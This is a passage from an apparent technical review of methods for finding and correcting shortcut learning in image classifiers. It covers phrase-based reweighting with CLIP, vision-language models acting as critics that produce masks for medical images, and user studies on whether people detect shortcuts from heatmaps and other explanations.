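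Since the results on hair colour varied so little, these odd phrases can't have done much worse than "men" on average. CLIP may rate "glasses" higher for pictures of men, which would let the phrase separate the genders indirectly. The reweighting may also help for reasons largely unrelated to the phrase. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) argues that several methods of this type succeed mainly because they happen to train on data with better-balanced groups. A comparison with random phrases would show how much the participants' insight contributed.

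Some participants noticed a pattern the researchers had not expected. The student often misclassified people with "dirty blonde" or bleached hair. This was a real weakness but not necessarily a shortcut, because dark blond hair is hard to classify even for someone who looks only at the hair.

### Thirty-one phrases for ImageNet

For ImageNet, the researchers wrote the phrases themselves. They first excluded classes with very high or very low accuracy, since these had too few mistakes or too few correct predictions to compare. A program then captioned the remaining images, extracted up to 50 keywords per class and selected the 100 classes whose keywords had the highest error scores. While writing the phrases, the researchers could see the ten best keywords for each class.

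They found 31 groups of images on which the student did badly. For example, it recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. It also had trouble with weasels in snow, rifles with wooden barrels and bathtubs with a person in them. Retraining with the 31 phrases and no new images raised the average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points.

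The researchers used the validation images both to find the groups and to measure the improvement. If they chose a group because one student did badly on it, another student would probably do somewhat better by chance, so selection may explain part of the gain. The weaknesses themselves look real, because the original student again did worse on the difficult group in 25 of the 31 classes on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of test images.

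Some of the 31 may not be spurious correlations. ImageNet also has a class for minivans, so a student that classifies an image of a car with a sliding door as "minivan" may have labeled the other object in the picture.

### Can a program write the phrase?

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) presents Bias-to-Text, a method that doesn't require a person to look at the mistakes. A program captions the misclassified images, extracts common keywords from the captions and ranks them by how much better they fit those images than the correctly classified ones. The method found the known problems with gender in the celebrity photographs and with backgrounds in Waterbirds.

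On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues compared the program's top keyword for each of the 31 classes with their own phrase. The two never matched. For bighorn sheep, the program suggested "goat", which is almost the class itself, while the researchers had written "rocky hillside". For spotlights, it suggested "street lamp", which applied to only one image. The student's accuracy was 45.2% on the groups picked out by the keywords and 21.1% on those picked out by the researchers, so the researchers had found much harder cases. Retraining with the keywords slightly lowered accuracy on the keyword groups, to 44.3%.

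This comparison favored the humans because it covered only classes in which the researchers had already found something, and the researchers had themselves seen suggested keywords. It may be best for a person to choose from a program's list, and Lee and colleagues recommend combining the two.

They also compared Clarify with RoboShot, which doesn't train on labelled images and instead has a language model rewrite CLIP's class descriptions. With a large CLIP network, RoboShot reached 45.2% worst group accuracy on Waterbirds and Clarify reached 81.8%. But training on labels alone gave 79.5% with the same network, so nearly all of the difference came from the labels. The phrase mattered far more on hair colour, where labels alone gave 25.7%, Clarify 88.8% and RoboShot 82.6%.

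More recent automated methods have the same difficulty finding the right words. Domino, one of the older ones, groups the mistakes and picks the closest description from a prepared list. When *CB-SLICE* (2026) tested Domino on the celebrity photographs, the list contained separate descriptions of men and women for every feature, such as "a photo of a male with blonde hair". Domino can describe a mistake in terms of gender only if somebody has already thought to include gender in the list.

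### Words that CLIP misreads

Several participants typed negated phrases such as "no water" or "not blond". Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that CLIP-type models treat "a dog" and "no dog" as nearly the same. In one test, CLIP had to choose the correct description of a photograph from four. It was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what was in the picture, and 3% of the time when that description stated what was missing. Larger networks did no better. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem largely to training captions, which seldom mention what a picture lacks.

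This mistake may do less harm in Clarify than one would expect, because if CLIP reads "no water" as "water", the phrase still separates birds on water from birds on land, and Group DRO treats the two groups alike. But the error score would get worse, because the classifier's mistakes would be below the threshold instead of above it. This could explain why "no water" was one participant's best phrase by worst-group accuracy but nobody's best by error score.

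Other kinds of words also vary in reliability. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) altered image captions and tested whether models still scored the original as the better match for the image. One CLIP network did so 95% of the time when the alteration changed an object, 83% when it changed a colour and 66% when it changed a number. A teacher can therefore expect a description that names an object, such as "forest", to work better than one that relies on a number, such as "two birds".

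### Phrases for medical images

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP has limited coverage of medical and scientific images. The pathologist in the follicle test could easily type "large follicle", but a model trained on ordinary captions may not be able to match that phrase to the right microscope images. A hospital tag is easier to match, since CLIP's training images presumably included plenty of printed text. The method cannot correct shortcuts that depend on a scanner's contrast or that the expert cannot put into words.

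One solution is to replace CLIP with a specialised model. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses one trained on chest X-rays and another trained on mammograms, though a language model proposes the phrases instead of a person. It compares the student's internal representations of correctly and wrongly classified images and retrieves the sentences from radiology reports that best match the difference. The language model reads these sentences and suggests what the student might depend on. For a collapsed lung, it suggested chest tubes, the drains that can also mislead a gaze map. The student detected about 98% of the cases with a tube and 31% of those without.

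Clarify keeps only the phrase with the highest error score for each class, so a second shortcut in the same class goes uncorrected. LADDER trains a separate last layer for each suspected feature and chooses among them for every new image. This raised accuracy on collapsed lungs without tubes from 60.3% to 76.2%, compared with 70.5% for DFR. Specialised models still have trouble with negation, however. When Alhamoud and colleagues asked two medical image-text models whether an X-ray did or did not show a shadow on the lung, their accuracy was 15.8 and 33.2 percentage points lower than on a question without negation.

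Reports and patient records can also reveal patterns that are hard to see in the image. LADDER found a gap of 19.5 percentage points between mammograms of patients aged 70 or over and the rest. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) also searches reports and metadata for groups on which a medical classifier fails. Neither search shows whether the feature it finds is spurious. In the mammograms, LADDER treated calcifications (small deposits of calcium) as a shortcut because the student missed more cancers without them. But radiologists look for certain calcifications as a sign of cancer, so a student that learned to ignore them would lose real evidence. Ghosh and colleagues therefore have clinicians check each suspected feature before the correction. Experts can also describe the classes themselves, as in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific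 Vision Models* (2025), where a vision-language model compares the student's explanations with that description.

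## Letting a vision-language model apply the expert's description

To use Clarify, the teacher has to look through the student's errors and work out what they have in common. A radiologist could more easily describe what an arthritic knee looks like, which requires no knowledge of the student. But the right-reasons loss can't use a description directly, because it needs a mask for every image it corrects. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Koebler, Kuhn, Thon and Buettner use a vision-language model to turn one description per class into hundreds of masks.

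### From a description to a mask

The descriptions are short. The one for osteoarthritis lists narrowed joint spaces, bone spurs, worn cartilage, denser bone and visible deformities. The rest is automatic:

1. A program selects the training images on which the student is most confident.
2. It computes a heatmap for each of them.
3. It divides the image into a few regions according to where the heatmap's positive scores lie.
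4. A vision-language model, the *critic*, receives the image, the regions and the description of the class. It writes a text on what each region covers and whether that is relevant.
5. A language model, the *judge*, reduces this text to a yes or no for each region.
6. The program combines the rejected regions into a mask, and the developers fine-tune the student with the right-reasons loss.

The program measures confidence by the entropy of the student's output:

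$$H(x) = -\sum_k \hat{y}_k \log \hat{y}_k$$

The entropy is 0.06 if the student gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.67 if it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The student should be most confident on images that contain the spurious feature, as the tests by Satriani and colleagues also suggested. In a set of knee radiographs, some of which had hospital tags, 56% of the lowest-entropy images had a tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images and 2% of the highest-entropy images.

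The heatmap method, DeepLIFT-SHAP, takes the difference between the student's score for this image and its average score and divides it among the pixels. The program keeps only the positive pixel scores $\Phi_i$, because a shortcut wrongly *raises* the score of a class, and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\max(\Phi_i, 0)}{\sum_m \max(\Phi_m, 0)}$$

It then fits a weighted Gaussian mixture to them, which means covering the positive evidence with $J$ soft elliptical blobs. Each blob has a centre $\mu_j$, a shape $\Sigma_j$ and a weight $\pi_j$, and $z_i$ is the position of pixel $i$:

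$$\max_{\pi,\mu,\Sigma} \; \sum_i p_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z_i \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

Suppose 60% of the positive evidence in a radiograph lies on a tag in the bottom left corner and 40% on the joint. With two blobs, the best fit puts one on the tag and one on the joint, with weights of about 0.6 and 0.4. Each pixel then belongs to the blob that fits it best, so the regions cover the whole image. Koebler and colleagues used three regions for digits and seven for medical images.

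GPT-4o served as both critic and judge in the main experiments. The critic receives the original image, a coloured map of its regions, an overlay of the two, and the true class. For a handwritten 6 from Decoy MNIST, the description was a vertical line that curves down to the left and closes into a loop. The critic labelled the pink region irrelevant because it was a decoy square, and the brown region relevant because it was part of the loop.

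The judge's prompt contains sample critiques with the verdict a person would give. An expert who disagrees with typical critiques can also steer the correction by changing these samples. During fine-tuning, every batch combines 8 masked images with 64 ordinary ones so that the student retains what it had learned about the causal feature.

### Dividing the heatmap instead of the image

A more obvious way to get regions is to divide the image itself into objects. Koebler and colleagues tried this on the knee images with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a widely used program for outlining objects. The verdicts were 87% accurate with both kinds of region, but worst-group accuracy rose by 11 percentage points with SAM's regions and 16 with the blobs.

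The reason is that SAM often put the tag and parts of the knee in the same segment. Either verdict on such a segment is wrong, because rejecting it penalises the student for using the joint and accepting it does nothing to stop the student using the tag. SAM divides the image along visible boundaries, regardless of which features the student uses. The blobs cover the regions that influence the student's prediction, so a tag with a strong influence tends to get its own blob. The blobs' advantage is plausible but not certain, as the standard deviations over seven training runs were 4 points for SAM and 6 for the blobs.

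Too few regions cause the same problem. With three regions on a skin photograph, one region could cover both a bandage and the lesion. On the knee images, verdict accuracy was 68% with three regions, 84% with five, and 86% with seven or nine.

Like hand-drawn masks, the blobs can't separate two features that occupy the same pixels. They also depend on a heatmap that reveals the shortcut.

### The prompts name the shortcut

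The prompts in Koebler and colleagues' supplementary material contain much more than the class description, which they present as the expert's main contribution. The critic's prompt for skin lesions describes adhesive bandages as colourful patches and labels them spurious. The one for knees does the same for the letters R and L at the edge of the image, and the one for digits includes a warning about squares in the corners.

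Somebody therefore had to know the shortcut before the correction began. With that information, the critic mostly has to find a printed letter in a coloured region of the knee images, which requires little knowledge of osteoarthritis. The experiments don't show whether the class description alone would have been enough. Repeating them without the warnings would test this, and for a hospital that doesn't yet know what its classifier has learned, that is the most important case.

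The descriptions can also introduce errors. The description of malignant lesions includes the feature that they cover a large area of the image, but this also depends on the camera's distance. This feature probably did little harm here, because the description served only to locate the lesion.

### Digits, knees and skin lesions

On Decoy MNIST, the program made masks for 256 of the 48,000 training images. Accuracy and the share of the heatmap outside the decoy both rose with the strength of the penalty, and came close to the results with perfect masks. At a strength of about 100,000, the penalty began to outweigh the label loss, and accuracy fell sharply.

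The two medical tasks used a ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and seven training runs each:

- **Knee radiographs.** The task was to tell healthy knees from those with moderate osteoarthritis. The researchers added the tags themselves, to 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. They used 1,000 training images, 256 of them for the correction, and 400 test images divided equally among the four groups.
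- **Skin lesions.** There were 1,800 training images per class. Half of the benign images contained a bandage, but only ten of the malignant ones did. The correction used 1,024 images, and bandages were equally common in both classes of the test set.

The researchers compared their method with DFR and two others. *Subsampling* discards images until every group is as small as the smallest. *Just Train Twice* trains a first network briefly, then trains a second that gives more weight to the images the first got wrong. The table gives average group accuracy, then worst group accuracy, in per cent.

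| Training | Knees | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 58.8 / 3.0 | 74.0 / 23.0 |
| DFR | 57.1 / 2.6 | 68.7 / 17.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 56.9 / 4.7 | 72.4 / 31.0 |
| Subsampling | 48.7 / 34.6 | 63.8 / 50.9 |
| Vision-language teacher | 59.5 / 19.1 | 74.9 / 44.6 |

Only the vision-language teacher improved worst-group accuracy in both tasks without lowering average accuracy. Subsampling raised worst-group accuracy further but lowered average accuracy by about ten points. Koebler and colleagues mention this only for the knees, but their figures show the same for skin lesions. The drop is not surprising, because with ten malignant images that have a bandage, subsampling leaves 40 of the 3,600 training images.

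The knee results are poor. The worst-group accuracy was 19.1%, while a coin toss would get about 50% in every group, so the corrected student was still following the tag. With an average accuracy of 59.5%, it had also learned little about osteoarthritis. Even if a penalty stops a student from using a tag, it doesn't teach the student to recognize the disease.

The two tasks also used the critic differently. In the knee task, it rejected only regions with a tag, because GPT-4o could not identify which part of the joint mattered. In the skin task, it rejected everything except the lesion. This stricter rule can remove shortcuts that nobody has noticed, such as shadows and reflections, and it seems to have made the student more robust. When the researchers altered the contrast of the test photographs, the corrected student lost 5.5 percentage points less accuracy than the original, and when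 they blurred the photographs, it lost 2.2 points less.

### How good does the teacher have to be?

Koebler and colleagues repeated the knee correction with a cheaper model and a newer one. The gains are in worst-group accuracy, expressed as a fraction of 1, with the standard deviation over seven runs. Prices are per million input tokens in November 2025.

| Critic and judge | Verdict accuracy | Gain | Standard deviation | Price |
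|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.02 | $0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.06 | $2.50 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.09 | $1.25 |

More accurate verdicts were associated with larger gains, but only three models were compared, and the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 overlap. Even with GPT-5, whose verdicts were all correct, worst-group accuracy reached only about 23%. Most of the remaining failure must therefore come from something else, such as the regions, the penalty or how poorly the student had learned the task.

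An open model, Llama 4 Scout, reached a verdict accuracy of 0.88, so hospitals that can't send images to an outside company have an alternative. A pair of Qwen3 models reached only 0.46. The researchers did not report correcting a classifier with either.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o-mini helped despite a verdict accuracy of 0.42. The figure is hard to interpret partly because the paper defines verdict accuracy in two ways. The main text defines it as the share of rejected regions that contain part of a tag, while the supplement defines it as the share of regions with a tag that the teacher rejects.

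The difference is large. The 256 images have seven regions each, or 1,792 in total. If 56% of the images have a tag and each tag lies in one region, 143 of those regions contain a tag. Under the supplement's definition, GPT-4o-mini found about 60 of these and missed about 83. Since Ross and colleagues needed only 50 marked images to change their student's rule, 60 good masks could well have produced the gain.

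Under the main text's definition, 58% of the rejected regions had no tag, which is still far better than chance because only 8% of all regions contain a tag. Many of the wrong rejections may have fallen on the dark background beside the knee, where a penalty does little harm.

Another possible explanation is that the verdicts hardly mattered. The correction adds 100 more passes through the training data, and a gradient penalty on almost any region makes a student's output vary more smoothly. A random teacher, like the one Bender and colleagues used for counterfactuals, would settle this. It would reject as many regions as GPT-4o-mini did, but choose them at random. A second control should use the same images and batches with no penalty. If the random teacher also produced a nine-point gain, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts would have contributed nothing, and only the further gains with GPT-4o and GPT-5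 could be due to better teaching.

### Eighteen people check the teacher

Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people to answer 26 questions about the two medical datasets. All had a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging. They first marked the regions they considered irrelevant, and agreed with the model's choices in 88% of cases. They then read the critic's reasoning and found it correct in 87% of cases. They preferred the student's heatmaps from after the correction to those from before it 86% of the time.

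The agreement on regions is less impressive if the researchers counted it region by region. When one region in seven contains a tag, a person who rejects nothing agrees with a perfect teacher on the other six, or 86%. The preference for the later heatmaps is also weak evidence of a better classifier, given what Viviano and colleagues found about heatmaps and generalisation.

The study can't show whether clinicians would agree with the teacher. Anyone can see that a printed L is not part of a knee, but only a specialist can tell whether a slight change at the edge of the bone is a spur or a projection effect. Clinicians might reject more of the critic's reasoning, or disagree among themselves. The participants also didn't write any class descriptions, although the method starts with one. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find this hard, because they have learned many visual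 patterns by experience and never put them into words.

### Teachers that never look at the student

Other recent methods use a vision-language model only to find the object. *Learning to Look* (2025) gives the model WeCLIP+ a phrase such as "a photo of a digit", and WeCLIP+ maps the matching area in each image. Training then pushes the student's attention towards that map. Developers can widen the map to cover the whole object, or reduce it to the object's outline if shape is what matters. In an undergraduate thesis at Brown University, Yang (2026) describes a similar method, Right for the Right Regions. It compares a vision-language model's maps with evidence inside the student instead of with input gradients, which Yang considers too noisy.

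These teachers don't receive the student's heatmap, so they aren't affected when it fails to show a shortcut. Everything outside the object is off limits from the start, as with the stricter rule for skin lesions. However, this doesn't reveal what the student was doing wrong. The approach also depends on the vision-language model finding the right area, which is easier for a digit than for early arthritis.

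### When the teacher has the same weakness

Vision-language models are also trained on images full of spurious correlations. If a student detects collapsed lungs by the chest drain, a critic that also associates drains with collapsed lungs may accept the region with the drain as relevant, and the correction will then leave the shortcut in place. The warnings in the prompts of Koebler and colleagues protect only against shortcuts that somebody already knows about.

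*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured this weakness in ordinary photographs. GPT-4 proposed things that often accompany an object, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and a detection program sorted photographs of the object by whether the companion was present. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three knee teachers, recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the companion and 67.6% without it. In images that didn't contain the object, it reported seeing the object 11.2% of the time with the companion and 1.4% without it. For Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, recognition still fell by 10.5 percentage points without the companion. The researchers chose the companion with the largest effect for each object, so these figures describe bad cases, not typical ones.

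Simple classifiers trained on the output of a model's image encoder, before any language processing, also showed similar gaps. This suggests that instructions alone can't remove the problem. On three open models, the gap stayed about as large when the prompt named the most misleading companion.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat better results from instructions. The researchers collected 124 questions about photographs in which a spurious feature, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, points to a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini answered 21.8% of them correctly, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, compared with 73.6% of ordinary questions. GPT-4o answered only 16.1% correctly, but the researchers had built the collection from its mistakes. When prompted to list possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them, GPT-4o reached 41.9%,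 about the level of guessing.

The critic's task differs somewhat from both tests. The critic has to decide whether a marked region matters to a class that the prompt has already named, which is different from recognising a hydrant in a warehouse. GPT-4o could find most of the tags on the knees when the prompt named them, which shows that performance on the two tasks can differ.

*MedQA-MM* (2026) lists clues that give away answers in collections of questions about medical images, including arrows, catheters and the markers that record how an X-ray was taken. These markers can correlate with how ill the patient is, so a model trained on such data may use them as evidence of illness.

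A model may also ignore the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave a medical model only the text of questions about chest X-rays. It scored 55.3%, more than two systems that also received the X-rays. The critic could also ignore the image, because its prompt contains the diagnosis and a list of signs to expect. It could report a bone spur that the description mentions but the radiograph doesn't show. Developers could check for this by pairing some images with the wrong description and seeing whether the critiques change.

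It would be better to find out what a teacher relies on before using it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with concept activation vectors for thousands of English words. CLIP rates how well each word fits each image, so nobody has to label the images by hand. In tests on artificial images where the spurious correlation had reversed, the method got the direction of the feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that used only the model's answers. But it failed for features defined by their position in the image, and it needs the model's gradients, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-4o or GPT-5.

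Developers can also retrain the teacher if it is an open model. Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on generated images that contained misleading features. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of spurious correlation it had not been trained on, but its overall performance fell by 14%.

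## Whether people notice that a model uses a shortcut

Every correction depends on a teacher who recognises the shortcut when looking at an explanation. The teacher can fail in three ways:

- The teacher doesn't see the feature, as when heatmaps of ovarian follicles gave no hint that the classifier might be using size.
- The teacher sees the feature but takes it for legitimate evidence. A doctor might accept a heatmap that highlights a chest drain, because patients with drains usually do have a collapsed lung.
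- The teacher objects to a feature that the model doesn't use.

The first two leave the shortcut in place, and the third starts a correction the model doesn't need. To find out how often people make these mistakes, researchers need models whose defects they know.

### Quality testers for dog classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

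The models classified ten dog breeds. One was sound, one had been trained on random labels, and one had a last layer with random weights. In another test, the sound model had to classify breeds it had never seen. The model with the shortcut had been trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so participants had little reason to suspect the model from its predictions.

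The table gives the mean ratings for three kinds of heatmap. The first shows the input gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

| Heatmap | Sound model | Model with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

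With the first two kinds, participants clearly preferred the model without the shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the model with the shortcut slightly higher. Whether they could tell the models apart therefore depended on a technical choice that a doctor or biologist would probably leave to the developers.

Most participants said that the shortcut model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected the model with random labels more firmly, with median ratings of 1 or 2, and their main reason was its wrong predictions. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people judge a model mostly by its predictions, even when they have heatmaps. This is a poor way to detect shortcuts, because a model that uses one is still right on most of the images a teacher sees. The researchers caution that participants recognised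 the breeds and so could check the predictions, and may behave differently in a task they know nothing about.

### When nobody has named the feature

In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much it helps to know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. The images were hand X-rays showing bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

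They first checked that each model really depended on the feature. If $x$ is an image without the feature, $x+s$ is the same image with it, and $j$ is the class it accompanied in training, the *spurious score* of a model $f$ is

$$\text{score} = P\big[f(x+s)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big]$$

Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to other age groups, and 180 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when someone pastes in the tag. The model's score is 180/200 = 0.9. The researchers counted a model as dependent if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores were below 0.1 for every feature and class.

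They then compared each model's heatmaps for tagged images with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The similarity measure is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for random noise. The table gives the results for the input gradient.

| Images | Model that depends on the tag | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

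The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as strongly for models that ignored it as for models that relied on it, and more strongly on the dog photographs. A teacher who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a model used a shortcut when it didn't. But when models did depend on the blurred background, their heatmaps' similarity to the ideal heatmap was only 0.13 to 0.29, so the teacher would probably miss that shortcut.

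A heatmap of an untagged image can't directly show that a model relies on the tag, because there is no tag to highlight. The dependent and sound models did produce rather different heatmaps for untagged hand X-rays, with a similarity of 0.37, but someone who inspects a single model has no sound version to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. One uses concept activation vectors to measure how strongly a class depends on a concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it rarely raised false alarms, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. The scores for medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, gave no sign of a problem, so the user has to suspect the tag before the method can find it.

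The other explanation lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, the list contains many other tagged X-rays, but the user has to choose a tagged X-ray to see this. The shortcut also made the listed images more likely to share the test image's class, which could make the model look more trustworthy than it was.

### Warned and unwarned participants

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

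| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who received both a warning and concept scores rejected the model with the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations reliably helps people find a shortcut they don't already suspect.

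The ratings suggest that heatmaps and concept scores did help a little without a warning. Both lowered the rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model at 4. With concept scores, the warning lowered both models' ratings by one point, so it may have made people stricter in general without making them better at telling the two models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

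*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. However, people can miss the necessary information even when an explanation contains it, as the testers in the 2020 study showed.

### Explanations that persuade the teacher

A teacher who sees the misleading feature may still accept it, particularly if they know little about the task. The best evidence comes from a study that did not use images. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) had people train a model to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers analysed data from 36 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in three groups of 12. The first group labelled records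 without help, the second also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most.

Participants first practised on 20 records with the answers revealed, and the researchers used their practice scores to measure task knowledge. Each participant then labelled 20 records for a model that had barely begun to learn and 20 for a more mature one.

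People with high task knowledge gave better labels when they saw the explanations than when they saw only the prediction, but people with low task knowledge gave worse ones. The less knowledgeable people also became more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, in which the model's reasoning pulls people towards its answer. The evidence is thin, since each group had only 12 people, and the effect on wrong agreement was only just statistically significant. The trained models were about equally accurate in all three groups.

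If the same effect occurs with images, explanations would be least useful to the teachers who most need help. A layperson has little basis for saying that a heatmap of a tissue sample highlights the wrong regions.

### What people want to correct

The participants who saw explanations could also comment on them in their own words. They left 258 comments, of which about 45% were unspecific, such as simple agreement. Ghai and colleagues sorted the other 142.

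| Comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Change the weight of a feature | 81 |
| Remove a feature, reverse its effect or add one | 28 |
| Rank or compare several features | 12 |
| Consider features in combination | 10 |
| Question the overall logic | 6 |
| Remark on changes in the explanation | 5 |

More than half asked for a feature to count more or less, for example by saying that the model put too much weight on being married. Most of the correction methods for images don't let the teacher express this. Masks and CAIPI's counterexamples, for instance, only let the teacher reject a region outright. A dermatologist who thinks a lesion's size should count a little, but less than its border, would have to either accept size or reject it.

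Participants usually commented on one feature at a time, and only one asked for a feature that was missing from the chart. Teachers of an image classifier may likewise object to a highlighted hospital tag more readily than they notice that the lung isn't highlighted.

They also rated the explanations higher when the model's prediction was correct. Ghai and colleagues see this as a useful extra training signal. But it is a worrying sign when a model uses shortcuts, because if people find the reasoning behind a right answer more convincing, they will tend to approve of shortcuts on the images where shortcuts work.

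### How well experts agree about the evidence

Experts should be harder to persuade, but methods that use an expert's mask also assume that another expert would have drawn roughly the same one. Researchers can check this with CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. According to *SHAMSUL* (2023), two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten kinds of findings on its images. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes how three other radiologists then marked the findings separately so that researchers could compare their marks with the original outlines.

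Radiologists are clearly better than Grad-CAM heatmaps at locating a finding on a chest radiograph. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the point that a radiologist considered most representative of a finding fell inside the reference outline for 88.8% of 520 findings. The brightest point of the heatmap did so for 57.5% with one network and 38.1% with another.

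Agreeing on the whole outline is harder. The usual measure, intersection over union, divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover. *CheXseg* (2021) reports that a network's overlap with the reference outlines was 156% higher than the radiologists' for atelectasis, in which part of the lung has lost its air. Since the overlap can't exceed 1, the radiologists' overlap was at most 1/2.56 = 0.39. For airspace opacity, a hazy or white area in the lung, the network's overlap was 70% higher, so the radiologists' was at most 0.59.

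An overlap of 0.39 is low enough to affect a correction. Suppose two radiologists each mark 100 pixels and 56 of them coincide. They mark 144 distinct pixels between them, so the overlap is 56/144 = 0.39. If developers treat the first radiologist's mask as the truth, the right-reasons loss will penalise the student for using 44 pixels that the second radiologist considers evidence. Developers could instead penalise only the pixels that neither radiologist marked, but the larger unpenalised area is more likely to include a spurious feature close to the disease, such as a drain.

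Even when the radiologists agree on a mask, it isn't a direct record of the disease. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) notes that the reference outlines are one group's reading of the images, without confirmation from pathology. It adds that part of any agreement arises because findings tend to appear in the same places. The paper measures this part by moving the radiologists' boxes to other positions and checking how well they still match.

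Gaze maps may be even less consistent. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) corrected for the general tendency to look at the centre of an image and found a correlation of only 0.028 between one radiologist's map and the average of the others. A mask made from one radiologist's eye movements therefore does little to predict where a colleague would look on that particular X-ray.

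*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) collected annotations of 3,611 images from 14 dermatologists, at least two of whom annotated each lesion. The dataset lists a feature if any dermatologist named it, so a model trained on the combined labels can't distinguish unanimous judgements from disputed ones. The dermatologists also knew the diagnosis and had to explain it, which may have encouraged them to find the expected signs. *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes a smaller dataset of 524 images, for which eight dermatologists marked diagnoses and visible signs.

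Such annotations are expensive, and even thousands may not be enough. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that the classifier from the 2023 study did not generalise well enough because it could learn only from annotated images. The researchers changed it so that it could also learn from unannotated images.

A correction can be reliable even when people disagree about outlines. Two radiologists might draw the edge of a hazy area differently, but both would almost certainly leave out a hospital tag. Disagreement matters most when the evidence has no clear border or lies next to the misleading feature.

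### Testing a suspicion by editing the image

One possible explanation for these findings is that people do badly because they can only look at what they are shown. Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explainability Requires Interactivity* that users should be able to change an image and see how the prediction changes. Their program uses a generative model that represents each photograph as a numerical code. The user mixes one photograph's code with those of others to alter features such as the hair or lighting, and the program displays the classifier's new score.

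Kirchler and colleagues tested their method on a network that detects smiles. The heatmaps concentrated on the mouth, as expected, so a teacher would not have objected. But in some photographs, closing an open mouth hardly changed the score. For one face with an uncertain prediction, darkening the skin and hair made the network confidently predict "not smiling", while adding make-up made it confidently predict "smiling". The network was trained on photographs of celebrities, and Kirchler and colleagues suggest that women at public events are more likely both to wear make-up and to smile.

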